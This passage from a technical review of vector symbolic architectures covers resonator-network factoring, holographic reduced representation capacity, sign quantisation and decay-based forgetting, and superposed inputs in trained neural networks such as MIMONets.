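where a could stand for an object's shape, b for its colour and d for its position. Unbinding requires two of the factors to find the third. With four codebooks of 100 codewords each, there are 100 million possible products, and storing them all as bipolar vectors of 10,000 components would take about 125 gigabytes.

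Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, introduced a network that searches many combinations at once. It keeps one estimate for each factor. Each estimate starts as the sum of all the codewords in its codebook, reduced to signs, and so resembles every candidate slightly. The network then updates the estimates in turn:

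1. Multiply c by the current estimates of b and d. If both were correct, the result would be exactly a.
2. Compute the dot product of this result with every codeword in the first codebook.
3. Add up those codewords, using the dot products as weights, and keep only the signs. This is the new estimate of a.
4. Do the same for b and d with the latest estimates of the other factors, and repeat until nothing changes.

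With three codebooks of 100 codewords, each starting estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.08 with the correct codeword. Using two such estimates to solve for the third factor gives a result whose cosine with the correct codeword is only 0.0064. In 10,000 dimensions, the correct codeword then scores 0.64 standard deviations above the average distractor, so many distractors score higher. But a slightly better estimate of one factor improves the next estimates of the others, so the correct combination can gradually emerge.

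Each update has the same form as one pass through a classical Hopfield network, except that its input comes from the other factors' estimates. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) therefore describes the system as several coupled Hopfield networks. If none of them holds too many codewords, the correct factors are a stable state, but the system may not reach it from its starting point.

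Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019), in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, measured how large a problem a resonator network can solve. They define its operational capacity as the largest number of combinations for which it identifies at least 99% of the factors, using at most one iteration per thousand combinations.

Capacity grew approximately with the square of the dimension. For three factors, their fitted curve is

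1,230,000 − 3,549N + 2.002N²

which gives about 34 million combinations for 5,000 dimensions and 166 million for 10,000. The coefficient of N² is only 0.29 for two factors, peaks at 2.0 for three and falls to 0.67 for seven. Kent and colleagues have no explanation for the peak at three, and the quadratic growth itself comes from simulations rather than a proof. Capacity is also lower when the codebooks differ greatly in size.

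Identifying one of 166 million combinations takes only about 27 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension. A single product has no crosstalk and could carry far more information, so the difficulty of the search sets the limit here.

The resonator network's capacity was about a hundred times that of six optimisation methods, including alternating least squares and gradient descent. Those methods always settle on an answer, but it is often wrong. In one test with 1,500 dimensions and three codebooks of 40 codewords, they solved about 70% of the problems, while the resonator network solved all of them. Wrong combinations are very rarely stable in a resonator network, so its state usually keeps changing until it reaches the right one. Above its capacity, the network may cycle through the same states or keep changing without settling.

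Well below capacity, the network could often find the factors even after 30% of the components of c had changed sign. Adding four other vectors to a bipolar vector and keeping only the signs of the sum flips about the same share of its components. In a real memory, however, the other vectors may also be valid products, so the network could settle on one of those instead.

Randomness can help the network escape from cycles. Langenegger, Karunaratne and colleagues (2022), in *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations*, ran a modified version on analogue memory chips, whose computations are slightly noisy. They also set all weak scores to zero before forming the weighted sum. They tested it on three codebooks of 256 codewords each, which give about 16.8 million combinations, using only 256 dimensions.

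| Version | Problems solved | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| original resonator network | 0% | – |
| weak scores removed, no noise | 95.76% | 3,802 |
| weak scores removed, noisy chips | 99.71% | 3,312 |

Removing weak scores accounts for most of the improvement, and the noise resolves most of the remaining failures. An average run on the chips computes about 2.5 million dot products to score the codewords, roughly one seventh as many as testing every combination would take, which is a modest saving at this size. In software simulations, the modified network's capacity was up to 100,000 times that of the original, even with vectors less than a quarter as long.

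*FactorHD* (2025) changes how the vectors encode objects and their classes to make factoring them less work. In its comparison, the original resonator network fails at a million combinations, and the version by Langenegger and colleagues falls below 99% accuracy at 10¹². Kent and colleagues' fit for three factors allows over 30 million combinations in 5,000 dimensions, so the original network's failure at a million is not a general limit.

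## Binding operators, component range and forgetting

The formula s = √(N/M) holds when unbinding adds no noise of its own, each component of the memory vector keeps its exact value, and all pairs have equal weight. Many practical memories fail to meet at least one of these conditions. This usually reduces capacity by a constant factor, with reductions ranging from a few percent to nearly threefold.

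### Unitary keys

In HRR, the noise that unbinding adds depends on the key. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a vector as N complex coefficients, one per frequency, shows why. Binding by circular convolution multiplies the key's coefficient by the value's coefficient at each frequency. If the key's coefficient has magnitude r and phase θ, binding multiplies the magnitude of the value's coefficient by r and adds θ to its phase.

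The exact inverse and Plate's approximate inverse both subtract θ again, but they treat the magnitude differently:

| Inverse | Its magnitude | Effect on the wanted value | Effect on crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 1/r | restores it fully | multiplies it by 1/r |
| approximate | r | multiplies it by r² | multiplies it by r |

At a frequency where r is 0.1, the exact inverse restores the value but multiplies the crosstalk's amplitude by ten and its power by a hundred. The approximate inverse nearly erases the value but reduces the crosstalk's amplitude to a tenth.

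For a Gaussian key, r² averages 1 but varies widely. A key with 512 components has about 255 independent frequencies, and the weakest of them has an expected r² of about 1/255. For a typical key of this length, the exact inverse multiplies the total power of the crosstalk by about 7. This factor grows slowly with the dimension, to about 9 for 4,096 components. But in about one key in thirty, a single weak frequency is enough to multiply the power by 30 or more.

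The approximate inverse leaves crosstalk power unchanged on average, and its own distortion adds only about as much noise as one extra pair. It is therefore usually the better choice when a memory holds more than one pair.

With a unitary key, there is no need to choose between the two inverses, because r is 1 at every frequency and they are the same vector. This vector restores the value exactly and leaves the strength of the crosstalk unchanged. Projection makes any key unitary by dividing each Fourier coefficient by its magnitude and transforming the result back.

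The benefit of unitary keys increases when a value is bound to several keys in succession. With Gaussian keys and approximate inverses, each key multiplies the value's coefficients by another random r², so the expected cosine between the recovered value and the original falls from 0.71 after one key to 0.5 after two and 0.35 after three. With unitary keys, the cosine stays at 1.

The sum of two unitary vectors is generally not unitary, and Plate builds some of his keys as sums, such as the role of "the one who eats". A system could project every sum back onto unitary vectors, but addition would then no longer be linear. Plate left open whether the lower noise is worth the constraint of keeping vectors unitary.

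### Linear growth in HRR

Plate's analysis predicts that the capacity of HRR grows almost linearly with the dimension. Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, did not find this when they tested ordinary Gaussian vectors. They stored M pairs, unbound each one, and compared the result with the right vector and M new random distractors. A retrieval failed if any distractor was more similar to the result than the right vector was. They defined capacity as the largest M with at most 3% failures, and estimated it from ten trials at each size.

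Ganesan and colleagues found that plain HRR had the lowest capacity of the schemes they compared, and that its capacity did not grow linearly with N. Projecting all the vectors onto unitary ones restored linear growth and matched the best alternative. They had found it difficult to use more than 10 pairs with plain HRR, and report that projection allowed accurate queries with up to 100 times as many. They note that plain HRR's capacity might still grow linearly at dimensions too large for them to test.

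Crosstalk theory does not predict such a large difference if plain HRR uses the approximate inverse. Plate's variances give almost the same noise for Gaussian and unitary keys once a memory holds many pairs. The exact inverse could produce one, because the one key in thirty that amplifies crosstalk thirtyfold would use up the entire 3% tolerance, and the typical amplification grows with N. Ganesan and colleagues attribute the low capacity partly to numerical instability and approximation error, but do not specify which inverse plain HRR used in this test.

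*A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* independently tested plain HRR with the approximate inverse. The required dimension rose roughly linearly with the number of pairs, from 2 to 50, and was only slightly higher than for bipolar vectors. Plate's claim therefore seems sound for the approximate inverse, and projection is a safeguard against the exact inverse.

In Ganesan and colleagues' test, even an ideal scheme's capacity would grow slightly less than proportionally with dimension, because the number of distractors rises with the number of pairs. The simple capacity formula gives about 39 pairs for 1,000 dimensions and 294 for 10,000, a 7.5-fold increase for ten times the dimension.

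They also show that, after projection, the average score stays near 1 for stored pairs and near 0 for others, even with 1,024 pairs in 256 dimensions. With that many pairs, however, individual scores should have a standard deviation of √(1,024/256) = 2, twice the gap between the averages. A single lookup would therefore be unreliable, but a method that needs only the average over many pairs can still use the memory.

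### Ten schemes at 99% accuracy

The tests in *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* used 1,000 random codewords, memories of 2 to 50 items or pairs, and 4 to 1,156 dimensions, with ten repetitions of each combination. The tests on plain sums required finding all the stored codewords. Those on bound pairs required recovering both members of each pair, using one to retrieve the other.

The table shows the number of dimensions needed to read 15 items or 15 pairs with 99% accuracy. The bit counts are for one memory vector with 15 pairs, assuming 1 bit per binary component, 4 bits per integer and 32 bits per real number or angle.

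| Scheme | Components of the memory vector | Binding | 15 items | 15 pairs | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDC-SEG | binary, from sparse codewords | shift each segment separately | 320 | 410 | 410 |
| BSDC-S | binary, from sparse codewords | shift the whole vector | 320 | 570 | 570 |
| FHRR | angles | add angles | 330 | 340 | 10,880 |
| MAP-I | integers | multiply components | 470 | 490 | 1,960 |
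| HRR | real numbers | circular convolution | 510 | 520 | 16,640 |
| VTB | real numbers | multiply by a block matrix | 510 | 550 | 17,600 |
| MBAT | real numbers | multiply by an N × N matrix | 510 | 570 | 18,240 |
| MAP-C | real numbers from −1 to 1 | multiply components | 640 | 620 | 19,840 |
| BSC | binary | XOR | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| MAP-B | +1 or −1 | multiply components | 790 | 780 | 780 |

Most of the derivations here use MAP-I, which has bipolar codewords and ordinary addition. For 1,000 codewords and a 1% error rate, the accuracy integral predicts that MAP-I needs about 33 dimensions per pair, or 490 for 15 pairs. The measured value for 15 pairs is also 490.

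The experiment is not precise enough to resolve differences of a few percent. The tested dimensions were all square numbers, which are about 45 apart near 500. The results for BSC and MAP-B also differ by 4% to 5%, even though the two are the same scheme in different notation (XOR on 0s and 1s corresponds to multiplying signs).

FHRR, the version of HRR with complex components, needs the fewest dimensions for pairs. Each component counts as two numbers, so FHRR should need only half as many dimensions as MAP-I, or about 245. But this implementation keeps only the angle of each summed component. For many pairs, that raises the required dimension by a factor of 4/π, or about 1.27, which gives about 310, reasonably close to the measured 340.

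Binding makes little difference to most schemes, as the theory for random keys predicts. The main exception is BSDC-S, which needs 78% more dimensions for pairs than for single items. The published comparison gives this increase as 44% because it divides by the larger figure. It again suggests that rising density is the cause, since the scheme combines vectors with a logical OR.

Colliding keys may be another reason. BSDC-S reduces each key to a single number, the distance it shifts the value. If all 570 shifts are equally likely, there is about a 17% chance that at least two of 15 keys share a shift, and a reader then cannot tell which value belongs to which key. Collisions would also explain why some readings still failed in high dimensions. MBAT showed similar scattered failures, and the tested version also reduced each key to one index. BSDC-SEG, which shifts each segment by its own distance,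 has far more possible keys and needs only 410 dimensions.

In tests with ten items per sum, the schemes ranked in the same order as the number of codewords varied. The order did change with the task. VTB was considerably more efficient than HRR at identifying the language of a text from three-letter sequences, although the two perform almost equally well on stored pairs.

### Equal dimension and equal memory

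Comparing schemes at equal dimension favours those that use more bits per component. FHRR needs less than half as many dimensions as MAP-B, but at 32 bits per angle its memory vector takes 14 times as much storage. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* counts dimensions because storage depends on the hardware and software. It notes that HRR does not need high precision for many tasks, so 32 bits per component is often wasteful. However, a programming language may not offer anything smaller than a standard number format.

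The codebook also takes up storage. MAP-I stores its sums as integers, but its codewords are bipolar and take 1 bit per component. A codebook of 1,000 codewords takes 490,000 bits in MAP-I and 780,000 in MAP-B, because MAP-B needs longer vectors. Each memory vector, however, takes 1,960 bits in MAP-I and only 780 in MAP-B. MAP-B therefore uses less storage overall only if more than about 250 memory vectors share the codebook.

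Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts, in *A comparison of geometric analogues of Holographic Reduced Representations*, match schemes by the number of memory cells instead of the dimension. This is necessary because the scheme they propose binds vectors with the geometric product, which does not preserve the number of components. The product of two vectors with n components has one component for their dot product and n(n − 1)/2 for the plane they span, so binding two 32-component vectors produces 497 components.

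Their test repeats one of Plate's, in which a memory holds thousands of similar statements, such as "2 × 3 = 6", and the task is to find a statement from an incomplete version of it. At comparable sizes, their scheme and binary vectors performed best, with well over 90% of the statements recognised. But a memory cell can hold a single bit or a real number, so equal numbers of cells do not guarantee equal storage either.

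### Keeping only the signs

MAP-B and BSC save storage by keeping only the sign of each component of the sum. To find the cost, take one component of the unbound vector and multiply it by the sign of the right value there. The result is 1 plus the sum of M − 1 random signs. Without the 1, it would be positive or negative with equal probability. For many pairs, the random sum is approximately normal with variance M, so its density near zero is 1/√(2πM). Adding 1 therefore raises the probability of a positive result to

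½ + 1/√(2πM)

The mean of the sign is twice the excess over ½, or √(2/(πM)). Over N components, the right codeword's mean score is N√(2/(πM)). A distractor's score is now a sum of N random signs, with standard deviation √N, so

s = √(2N/(πM))

This is about 80% of the value for the exact sum, so with 100 pairs in 10,000 dimensions, s falls from 10 to 8. Restoring s takes π/2 (about 1.57) times as many dimensions.

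The measured ratio for 15 pairs is 780/490, or 1.59. An exact count gives 1.52, since the factor is smaller for few pairs, and either value is within the precision of the experiment. For three pairs the factor is only 1.33. With an even number of pairs, some components are zero and have no sign. Choosing the sign at random has the same effect as adding one more random pair to the memory.

Slightly finer rounding recovers most of the loss. The table assumes normally distributed components and optimally placed rounding levels. Both factors are relative to the number of dimensions the exact sum needs.

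| Levels | Bits per component | Dimensions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.13 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.04 | 3.11 |

Keeping only the sign of each component requires the most dimensions but the fewest bits. Four levels per component suit a system in which longer vectors cause other problems, such as a larger codebook or slower cleanup.

These factors apply only if the system rounds once, after adding all the pairs. If it instead rounds to signs after every addition and breaks ties at random, each addition halves the cosine of everything already stored, because the new bipolar vector cancels half of the memory vector's components and those then receive random signs. In 10,000 dimensions, s is 50 for the newest pair, 25 for the one before it, then 12.5 and 6.25. With 1,000 codewords, only about four pairs remain readable at a 1% error rate, compared with roughly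 190 if the system rounds once at the end.

### Clipping after every addition

A memory forgets old pairs more slowly as new ones are added if its components have a wider range. Frady and colleagues analyse memories that clip each component to the range from −κ to κ after every addition. With bipolar codewords, each component is a whole number with 2κ + 1 possible values, so storing it takes log₂(2κ + 1) bits.

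Clipping makes the components depend on the order of the additions, so the simple variance formula no longer applies. Frady and colleagues instead track the probability of each possible value of a component, measured relative to the sign of the codeword of interest. The pair of interest moves the component up by 1, unless it is already at κ. Each of the other pairs moves it up or down by 1 with equal probability, unless that would take it out of range. The mean and variance of the final distribution give s.

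For κ = 1, the possible values are −1, 0 and 1. After many additions, each has a probability of one third. Storing a new pair then changes the probabilities as follows:

| Time | −1 | 0 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the pair | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| just after it | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| one pair later | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| two pairs later | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

The signal halves with each addition, as it does with signs alone, but starts from a higher level. In general, the values of a full memory are spread evenly over the range and have a variance of κ(κ + 1)/3. A larger κ therefore means more noise for the newest pairs but lets older ones last longer. The predicted accuracy matched simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 27 codewords. A smooth limit, the hyperbolic tangent, had much the same effect as clipping.

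Widening the range lets a reader recover more information from a finite sequence but takes more storage. Frady and colleagues find that the information recovered per stored bit is highest at 4 to 6 bits per component, depending on the number of codewords, which corresponds to clipping at roughly ±8 to ±32. The best range should also depend on the dimension, because a longer vector can hold more pairs and needs a wider range to retain them.

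This optimum applies to a memory that clips after every addition. If the system can add all the pairs before rounding, storing one bit per component gives more information per stored bit. For 1,000 codewords and separate scoring, the information rate of an exact sum is at most about 0.43 bits per dimension. Keeping only the signs reduces it to 0.27 but requires only one stored bit per dimension. A clipped memory with 4 bits per component recovers at most about 0.11 bits per stored bit.

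### Endless input

If a memory keeps receiving pairs and never forgets, all of them eventually become unreadable, the newest along with the oldest, because every pair has the same weight. Clipping and decay both prevent this. Decay multiplies the memory vector by a constant λ slightly below 1 before adding each new pair.

A pair stored K steps ago then contributes λ^K N to the right codeword's score. The noise variance is the sum of the contributions from all the pairs,

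N(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = N/(1 − λ²)

so

s = λ^K √(N(1 − λ²))

With N = 10,000 and λ = 0.99, s is 14.1 for the newest pair. Under the simple capacity formula, s must be at least 6.58 for a 1% error rate with 1,000 codewords. Each pair's s stays above this level for about 75 steps, so the memory holds about the last 75 pairs, however many came before them. The accuracy integral gives a figure of about 90.

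Other decay rates give different spans with the same formula:

| λ | s for the newest pair | Age K of the oldest readable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 31.2 | 30 |
| 0.98 | 19.9 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 14.1 | 75 |
| 0.994 | 10.9 | 84 |
| 0.997 | 7.7 | 54 |
| 0.998 | 6.3 | none |

Fast decay makes recent pairs more reliable than necessary and soon loses the rest. Very slow decay leaves so many old pairs that even the newest falls below the required reliability. The best decay rate for this task is about 0.994.

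Decay redistributes the signal without increasing it. The squares of s for all the pairs ever stored add up to N, just as they do for M equally weighted pairs with s² = N/M each. An ideal memory would give every readable pair exactly the required s² and the older ones nothing. Exponential decay instead gives recent pairs more than they need and leaves the rest on pairs too old to read. Even at the best decay rate, the number of readable pairs is 1/e, or 37%, of what a memory without decay could hold, which in this example means 85 instead of 231.

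The best decay rate also depends on the purpose. Frady and colleagues look for the λ that maximises the total information in the memory, and find that larger codebooks require faster decay. With a larger codebook, each answer provides more bits but needs a higher s, so it is better to keep a shorter history that can be read more reliably.

For a finite sequence of M pairs, their formula is

s = λ^K √(N(1 − λ²)/(1 − λ^(2M)))

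which approaches √(N/M) as λ approaches 1. They state that s always increases with λ, which would make decay pointless for a finite sequence. This is true only for the older half of the sequence. For the newest pair, s is lower without decay, because all the earlier pairs then add noise at full strength. Decay can therefore be useful even in a short sequence if recent entries matter more. A λ above 1 has the opposite effect and favours the oldest pairs, although the memory vector then needs regular rescaling to stop its components from growing without limit.

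Decay and clipping can give a memory a similar span. Frady and colleagues compare them by matching their noise variances, which gives clipping a time constant, the number of steps in which the signal falls to about 37%:

τ = −2 / ln(1 − 3/(κ(κ + 1)))

By this formula, clipping at ±12 has a time constant of about 103 steps, compared with 99.5 for λ = 0.99. The match is only approximate because the signal in a clipped memory does not decline exactly exponentially. Calculating the probabilities step by step gives about 68 readable pairs for ±12 in the example above, slightly fewer than with decay. But a clipped component has only 25 possible values, so it fits in 5 bits, whereas multiplying by 0.99 produces fractions that need higher precision.

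Forgetting can also replace outdated values without the retrieval and subtraction that explicit overwriting requires. If a key receives a new value Δ steps after its old one, unbinding returns the new value at full strength and the old one at λ^Δ. With λ = 0.99 and 10,000 dimensions, more than 1% of readings still return the old value if Δ is less than about 26. Decay therefore suits keys that change rarely compared with the rate at which new pairs arrive, while a key that changes every few steps needs explicit overwriting.

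## Superposed bindings in trained neural networks

The formula s = √(N/M) applies when a sum is unbound directly and the result is compared with independent random codewords. Some trained networks instead compute on the sum before unbinding it, so that several inputs share one pass through the network. Others learn the vectors they store, so the codewords are no longer random.

### Interference inside nonlinear layers

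In the MIMONets of Menet and colleagues, each input has its own random key. The program adds the bound inputs, passes the sum through a network f once, and unbinds the output separately for each input. If f were linear, then

f(k₁∘v₁ + k₂∘v₂) = f(k₁∘v₁) + f(k₂∘v₂)

and the second term would be ordinary crosstalk. But a linear network can only multiply its input by a matrix, so useful networks put a nonlinear function between their layers.

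ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one input contributes 3 to a component and another contributes −2. ReLU leaves their sum, 1, unchanged, but applied to each contribution separately it would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The difference of 2 depends on both inputs together. Linear theory has no such term, because it treats the noise from other pairs as independent of the wanted value.

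If the contributions are independent, normally distributed and equally strong, interactions between inputs account for about 15% of the variance of ReLU's output with two inputs and about 21% with four. Menet and colleagues use a parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a learned constant instead of zero. With a constant of 0.5, the share for two inputs falls to about 2%.

A penalty during training also pushes each convolutional layer to preserve dot products, so that near-orthogonal inputs stay near-orthogonal. Wide layers add dimensions, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the original sum forward. Any function that preserves all dot products exactly is linear, so the network necessarily loses some separation when it computes a nonlinear function.

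### Several images in one pass

The image version, MIMOConv, is based on a 28-layer convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image. The first layer processes each image separately and outputs a grid with a 64-component vector for each position. MIMOConv then binds every vector to that image's key by circular convolution. Using the same key at every position keeps neighbouring positions next to each other, so the later layers can still detect local patterns.

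With four images and N = 64, the HRR formula predicts that a vector read back from a single position in this sum would have a cosine of only about 0.45 with the stored vector. But the network only has to choose one of 10 or 100 classes, and it pools evidence from all positions before unbinding.

The table shows average accuracy over five training runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

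| Images per pass M | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Multiply-and-add operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.49% | 83.19% | 5.34 billion |
| 2 | 96.93% | 82.30% | 2.67 billion |
| 4 | 95.58% | 78.44% | 1.33 billion |

Menet and colleagues compare these results with an ordinary network of the same design, which reaches 96.82% and 81.62%. Processing two images per pass loses no accuracy relative to that network, but the penalty on the layers improves the ordinary network too, to 97.31% and 82.38%. Compared with MIMOConv's results for single images, accuracy falls by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points with two images per pass, and by 1.9 and 4.8 points with four.

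The loss also depends on the task. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy falls only from 97.17% to 96.84% with four images per pass. On handwritten digits, a much smaller version with 16 images per pass reaches 80.4% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for an earlier method, DataMUX. The linear formula cannot predict these figures from N and M alone, because they also depend on how clearly the network separates the classes.

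A single trained network can run at different speeds by varying how many different images it processes at once. At its slowest setting, it binds one image to all four keys and averages the four answers, reaching 82.52% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Accuracy is 80.48% with two different images and 78.19% with four, which is close to the accuracy of the network trained only for four.

Menet and colleagues found that fixing the random binding keys during training did not reduce accuracy, but they always trained the matrices that unbind the output. In linear theory, the binding key determines how to unbind, but this no longer holds after many nonlinear layers, so the network has to learn a separate unbinding operation for each input.

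### Superposition in attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, present a different problem. Their attention layers give each position in a sequence a query vector and an attention key, which is separate from the binding key. The dot product of one position's query with another's attention key determines how much information passes between them. If two sequences share the same vectors, this dot product becomes

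(q₁ + q₂)·(k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₂·k₂ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁

Random binding keys make the last two terms small. The first two terms are each needed for a different sequence, but they are added into a single number, and no later unbinding can separate them. Each sequence therefore uses attention weights that depend partly on the other sequence.

MIMOFormer, the transformer version of MIMONets, avoids this by arranging the inputs in a grid. It sums the attention keys along each row and the queries down each column. A row and a column share only one input, so each dot product contains only one wanted term. The method needs linear attention, a simplified form of attention that never reduces the comparison of two positions to a single number. It also saves less work, because the speedup in a square grid is only the square root of the number of inputs. Four inputs run about twice as fast as they would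 separately.

Menet and colleagues also bound the probability that the other inputs distort a dot product by more than a given percentage. Their bound requires the dimension to grow with the square of the number of other inputs. Adding up the variances of the unwanted terms suggests linear growth, as in ordinary crosstalk, so the bound probably overstates the required dimension. In either case, small dot products need the most dimensions, because the same noise distorts them by a larger percentage.

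The design was tested on five long-sequence tasks. The table shows average accuracy for models with one wide layer. The results for four terms and attention only come from a training schedule that starts with two terms.

| Terms in each sum | Attention only | Attention and feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 47.8% |

Menet and colleagues describe the last two rows as processing two and four inputs at once, although full grids of these sizes would hold four and sixteen. The feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear network to each position, and computing them on the sum lowers accuracy much more than superposing attention alone. In one of the five tasks, evaluating nested lists of operations, accuracy drops from 39.4% to 18.5% with four terms.

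Two artificial tasks show the grid's contribution. Both depend on accurate attention because the model must find an earlier item in a sequence and recall what followed it. With two terms in each sum, MIMOFormer scored 96.5% and 99.4% on these tasks, while DataMUX, which superposes inputs without separating their attention weights, scored 20.0% and 6.1%.

### Queries that share one encoding

The effect of a nonlinear step is easier to calculate in a simpler system. In *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing*, Zhao, Pandey and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that turn each input into a much longer vector. The encoder multiplies an input of N numbers by a random matrix with L rows, then uses each of the L results as the angle of a complex number of length 1. Each class has a prototype, which is a weighted sum of encoded training examples. The classifier chooses the class whose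 prototype is most similar to the encoded query.

Encoding takes most of the time, so Zhao and colleagues encode M queries together. Each query is assigned a slot, whose fixed random key reorders the query's components and flips some of their signs. The program adds the M transformed queries, encodes the sum once, and compares the encoded sum with a separate set of prototypes for each slot. The tests covered ten datasets, with N between 64 and 2,048, L between 1,000 and 10,000, and M from 2 to 10.

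Adding two inputs before encoding adds their angles. The encoded sum is therefore the componentwise product of the separate encodings, up to scale, so the encoder turns superposition into a form of binding. This product keeps some of the original direction because the inputs have length 1 and, with the chosen encoder, each extra query typically turns a component by a random angle of only about 57°. If the random angles were spread all round the circle, the product would resemble none of the separate encodings.

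Each score shrinks on average by a factor of exp(−(M − 1)/2). The table applies this to two classes whose scores differ by 0.1 for a single query.

| Queries M | Factor | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the common factor does not change which class scores highest. But the random error from using a finite number of components does not shrink with that factor. For L = 10,000 and several queries, this error is about 0.007 in each score. Each added query would require about 2.7 times as many components to keep the same ratio of signal to error, whereas the dimension of a linear memory only has to grow in proportion to M. In the experiments, longer vectors tolerated more queries. With four queries and both corrections described below, the average loss was 8.31 percentage points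 for L = 1,000 and 2.67 for L = 10,000.

The other source of error is ordinary crosstalk between the queries before encoding. For inputs of length 1, the theory predicts that the unwanted overlap has a typical size of √((M − 1)/N), relative to the distance between the query and a training example. Measurements on the real datasets matched this prediction to within 0.1% on average. Because the inputs were sensor readings, images and texts rather than random codewords, this match confirms that random keys alone can provide the independence the linear formula requires.

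This overlap does not determine how many queries a dataset can tolerate. Airline tweets had 64 input components, compared with 784 for handwritten digits, and therefore relatively large overlaps. Yet accuracy declined more gradually with many queries on the tweets than on the digits. A dataset with widely separated class scores can tolerate more distortion. Across settings with up to six queries, the average distortion of the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss of accuracy.

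### Adaptation and recomputation

Plain superposition lost more accuracy than the corrected versions at every M and L tested. The first correction trains the prototypes on mixed queries. If a slot gives the wrong class, training moves the correct class's prototype towards the encoded mixture and the wrong class's prototype away from it. The encoder and the keys stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, but in a separate test the first 20 produced 86% to 92% of the improvement.

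The second correction is similar to Plate's rule of giving no answer when the two best scores are too close. The program finds the 20% of queries with the smallest gap between their two highest scores and encodes each one again by itself. In tests on selected datasets, this group contained about 67% of the errors when two queries shared an encoding and 54% when four did, compared with the 20% expected from a random group of the same size.

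The next table gives the average results for L = 10,000. The speedups are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The ordinary classifier is right 84.39% of the time.

| Queries M | Change after adaptation | Speedup | Change with 20% recomputed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.09 points | 1.92× | +0.37 points | 1.39× |
| 3 | −4.21 points | 2.78× | −1.16 points | 1.78× |
| 4 | −7.11 points | 3.58× | −2.67 points | 2.08× |

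The gain of 0.37 points is smaller than its standard error of 0.42, so it shows only that the corrected version roughly matches the ordinary classifier. Recomputation is not always worthwhile, because two queries with adaptation alone are slightly faster than three with recomputation and lose about the same amount of accuracy. Recomputing a fifth of all queries also limits the speedup to less than fivefold, however many queries share an encoding.

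On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, four queries with both corrections ran 2.01 times as fast as separate encoding, with a loss of 2.26 points on four of the datasets. With two queries, recomputation reduced the measured speedup from 1.79 times to 1.19 times. The extra prototypes take little storage because all slots share the large random matrix. With four queries, storage rises by 13%, or by 29% with recomputation, which needs a second set of prototypes.

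### Networks that output bound pairs

In the systems described so far, the program builds the sum and the network processes it. A network can also learn to produce the sum itself. In 2021, Ganesan and colleagues trained a network to predict labels this way. It outputs one HRR vector that represents all the labels of an example, instead of a separate number for every possible label. Ten labels from a list of 100,000 in a vector of 1,000 components give s = 10, which is in principle enough for nearly perfect readings, but errors in the network's prediction add to the crosstalk.

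That method needs labelled examples. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues instead train an image model without labels, and want each value in its HRR to describe one property of the picture, such as an object's colour or size. This separation of properties is called disentanglement. The model works in five steps:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a vector z with N = 512 components.
2. The program unbinds z with each of M = 9 fixed random keys.
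3. A small network removes some of the noise from each reading.
4. Cleanup replaces each result with the nearest of D = 512 learned codewords.
5. The program binds these codewords to their keys again and adds them up, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from the sum.

For nine pairs of independent random codewords, Plate's variances give an error rate of roughly one reading in a thousand, so crosstalk should cause few errors at this size. However, the codewords here are learned, and the training penalties control their average length, mean and variance, but not their overlaps. Similar codewords may therefore be harder to distinguish than this estimate suggests.

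### How many pairs to put in the learned vector

More pairs allow the model to describe more properties separately, but they also make every reading noisier. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues derive a limit on the information in the whole vector, which is the smaller of

M × (N/2) log₂(1 + 1/M) and M log₂ D

bits. The first expression treats the other pairs as independent noise, and the second is the most that M choices from the codebook can convey. For N = 512, the first gives:

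| Pairs M | Bits per pair | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 9 | 39 | 350 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 365 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 367 |

Beyond a few pairs, each additional pair adds little to the total information the vector can carry, so the share per pair shrinks. The total approaches 0.72N bits, the same limit as for separate scoring of random codewords. A choice from 512 codewords provides at most 9 bits, so with nine pairs the codebook limits the model to 81 bits, far below the 350 that crosstalk allows. Crosstalk becomes the tighter limit only above 40 pairs. These figures assume ideal coding. With random codewords and a 1% error rate, the simple capacity formula gives a capacity of only about 12 pairs.

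For this reason, Velasquez Olivera and colleagues use 1.5 times as many pairs as properties to separate, whereas earlier work used twice as many. Their experiments varied the dimension and the codebook size, and they leave the ratio of dimension to number of pairs for later study. The evidence for how M affects the trained model therefore comes mainly from the noise calculation.

They compared the HRR model with four others on four collections of computer-generated or photographed scenes. The HRR model averaged 0.68 on a 0-to-1 measure of whether each part of the description depends on only one property. The next best model scored 0.65, and a model with a learned codebook but no binding scored 0.57. On photographs of real objects, the HRR model scored 0.51, behind the best model's 0.56.

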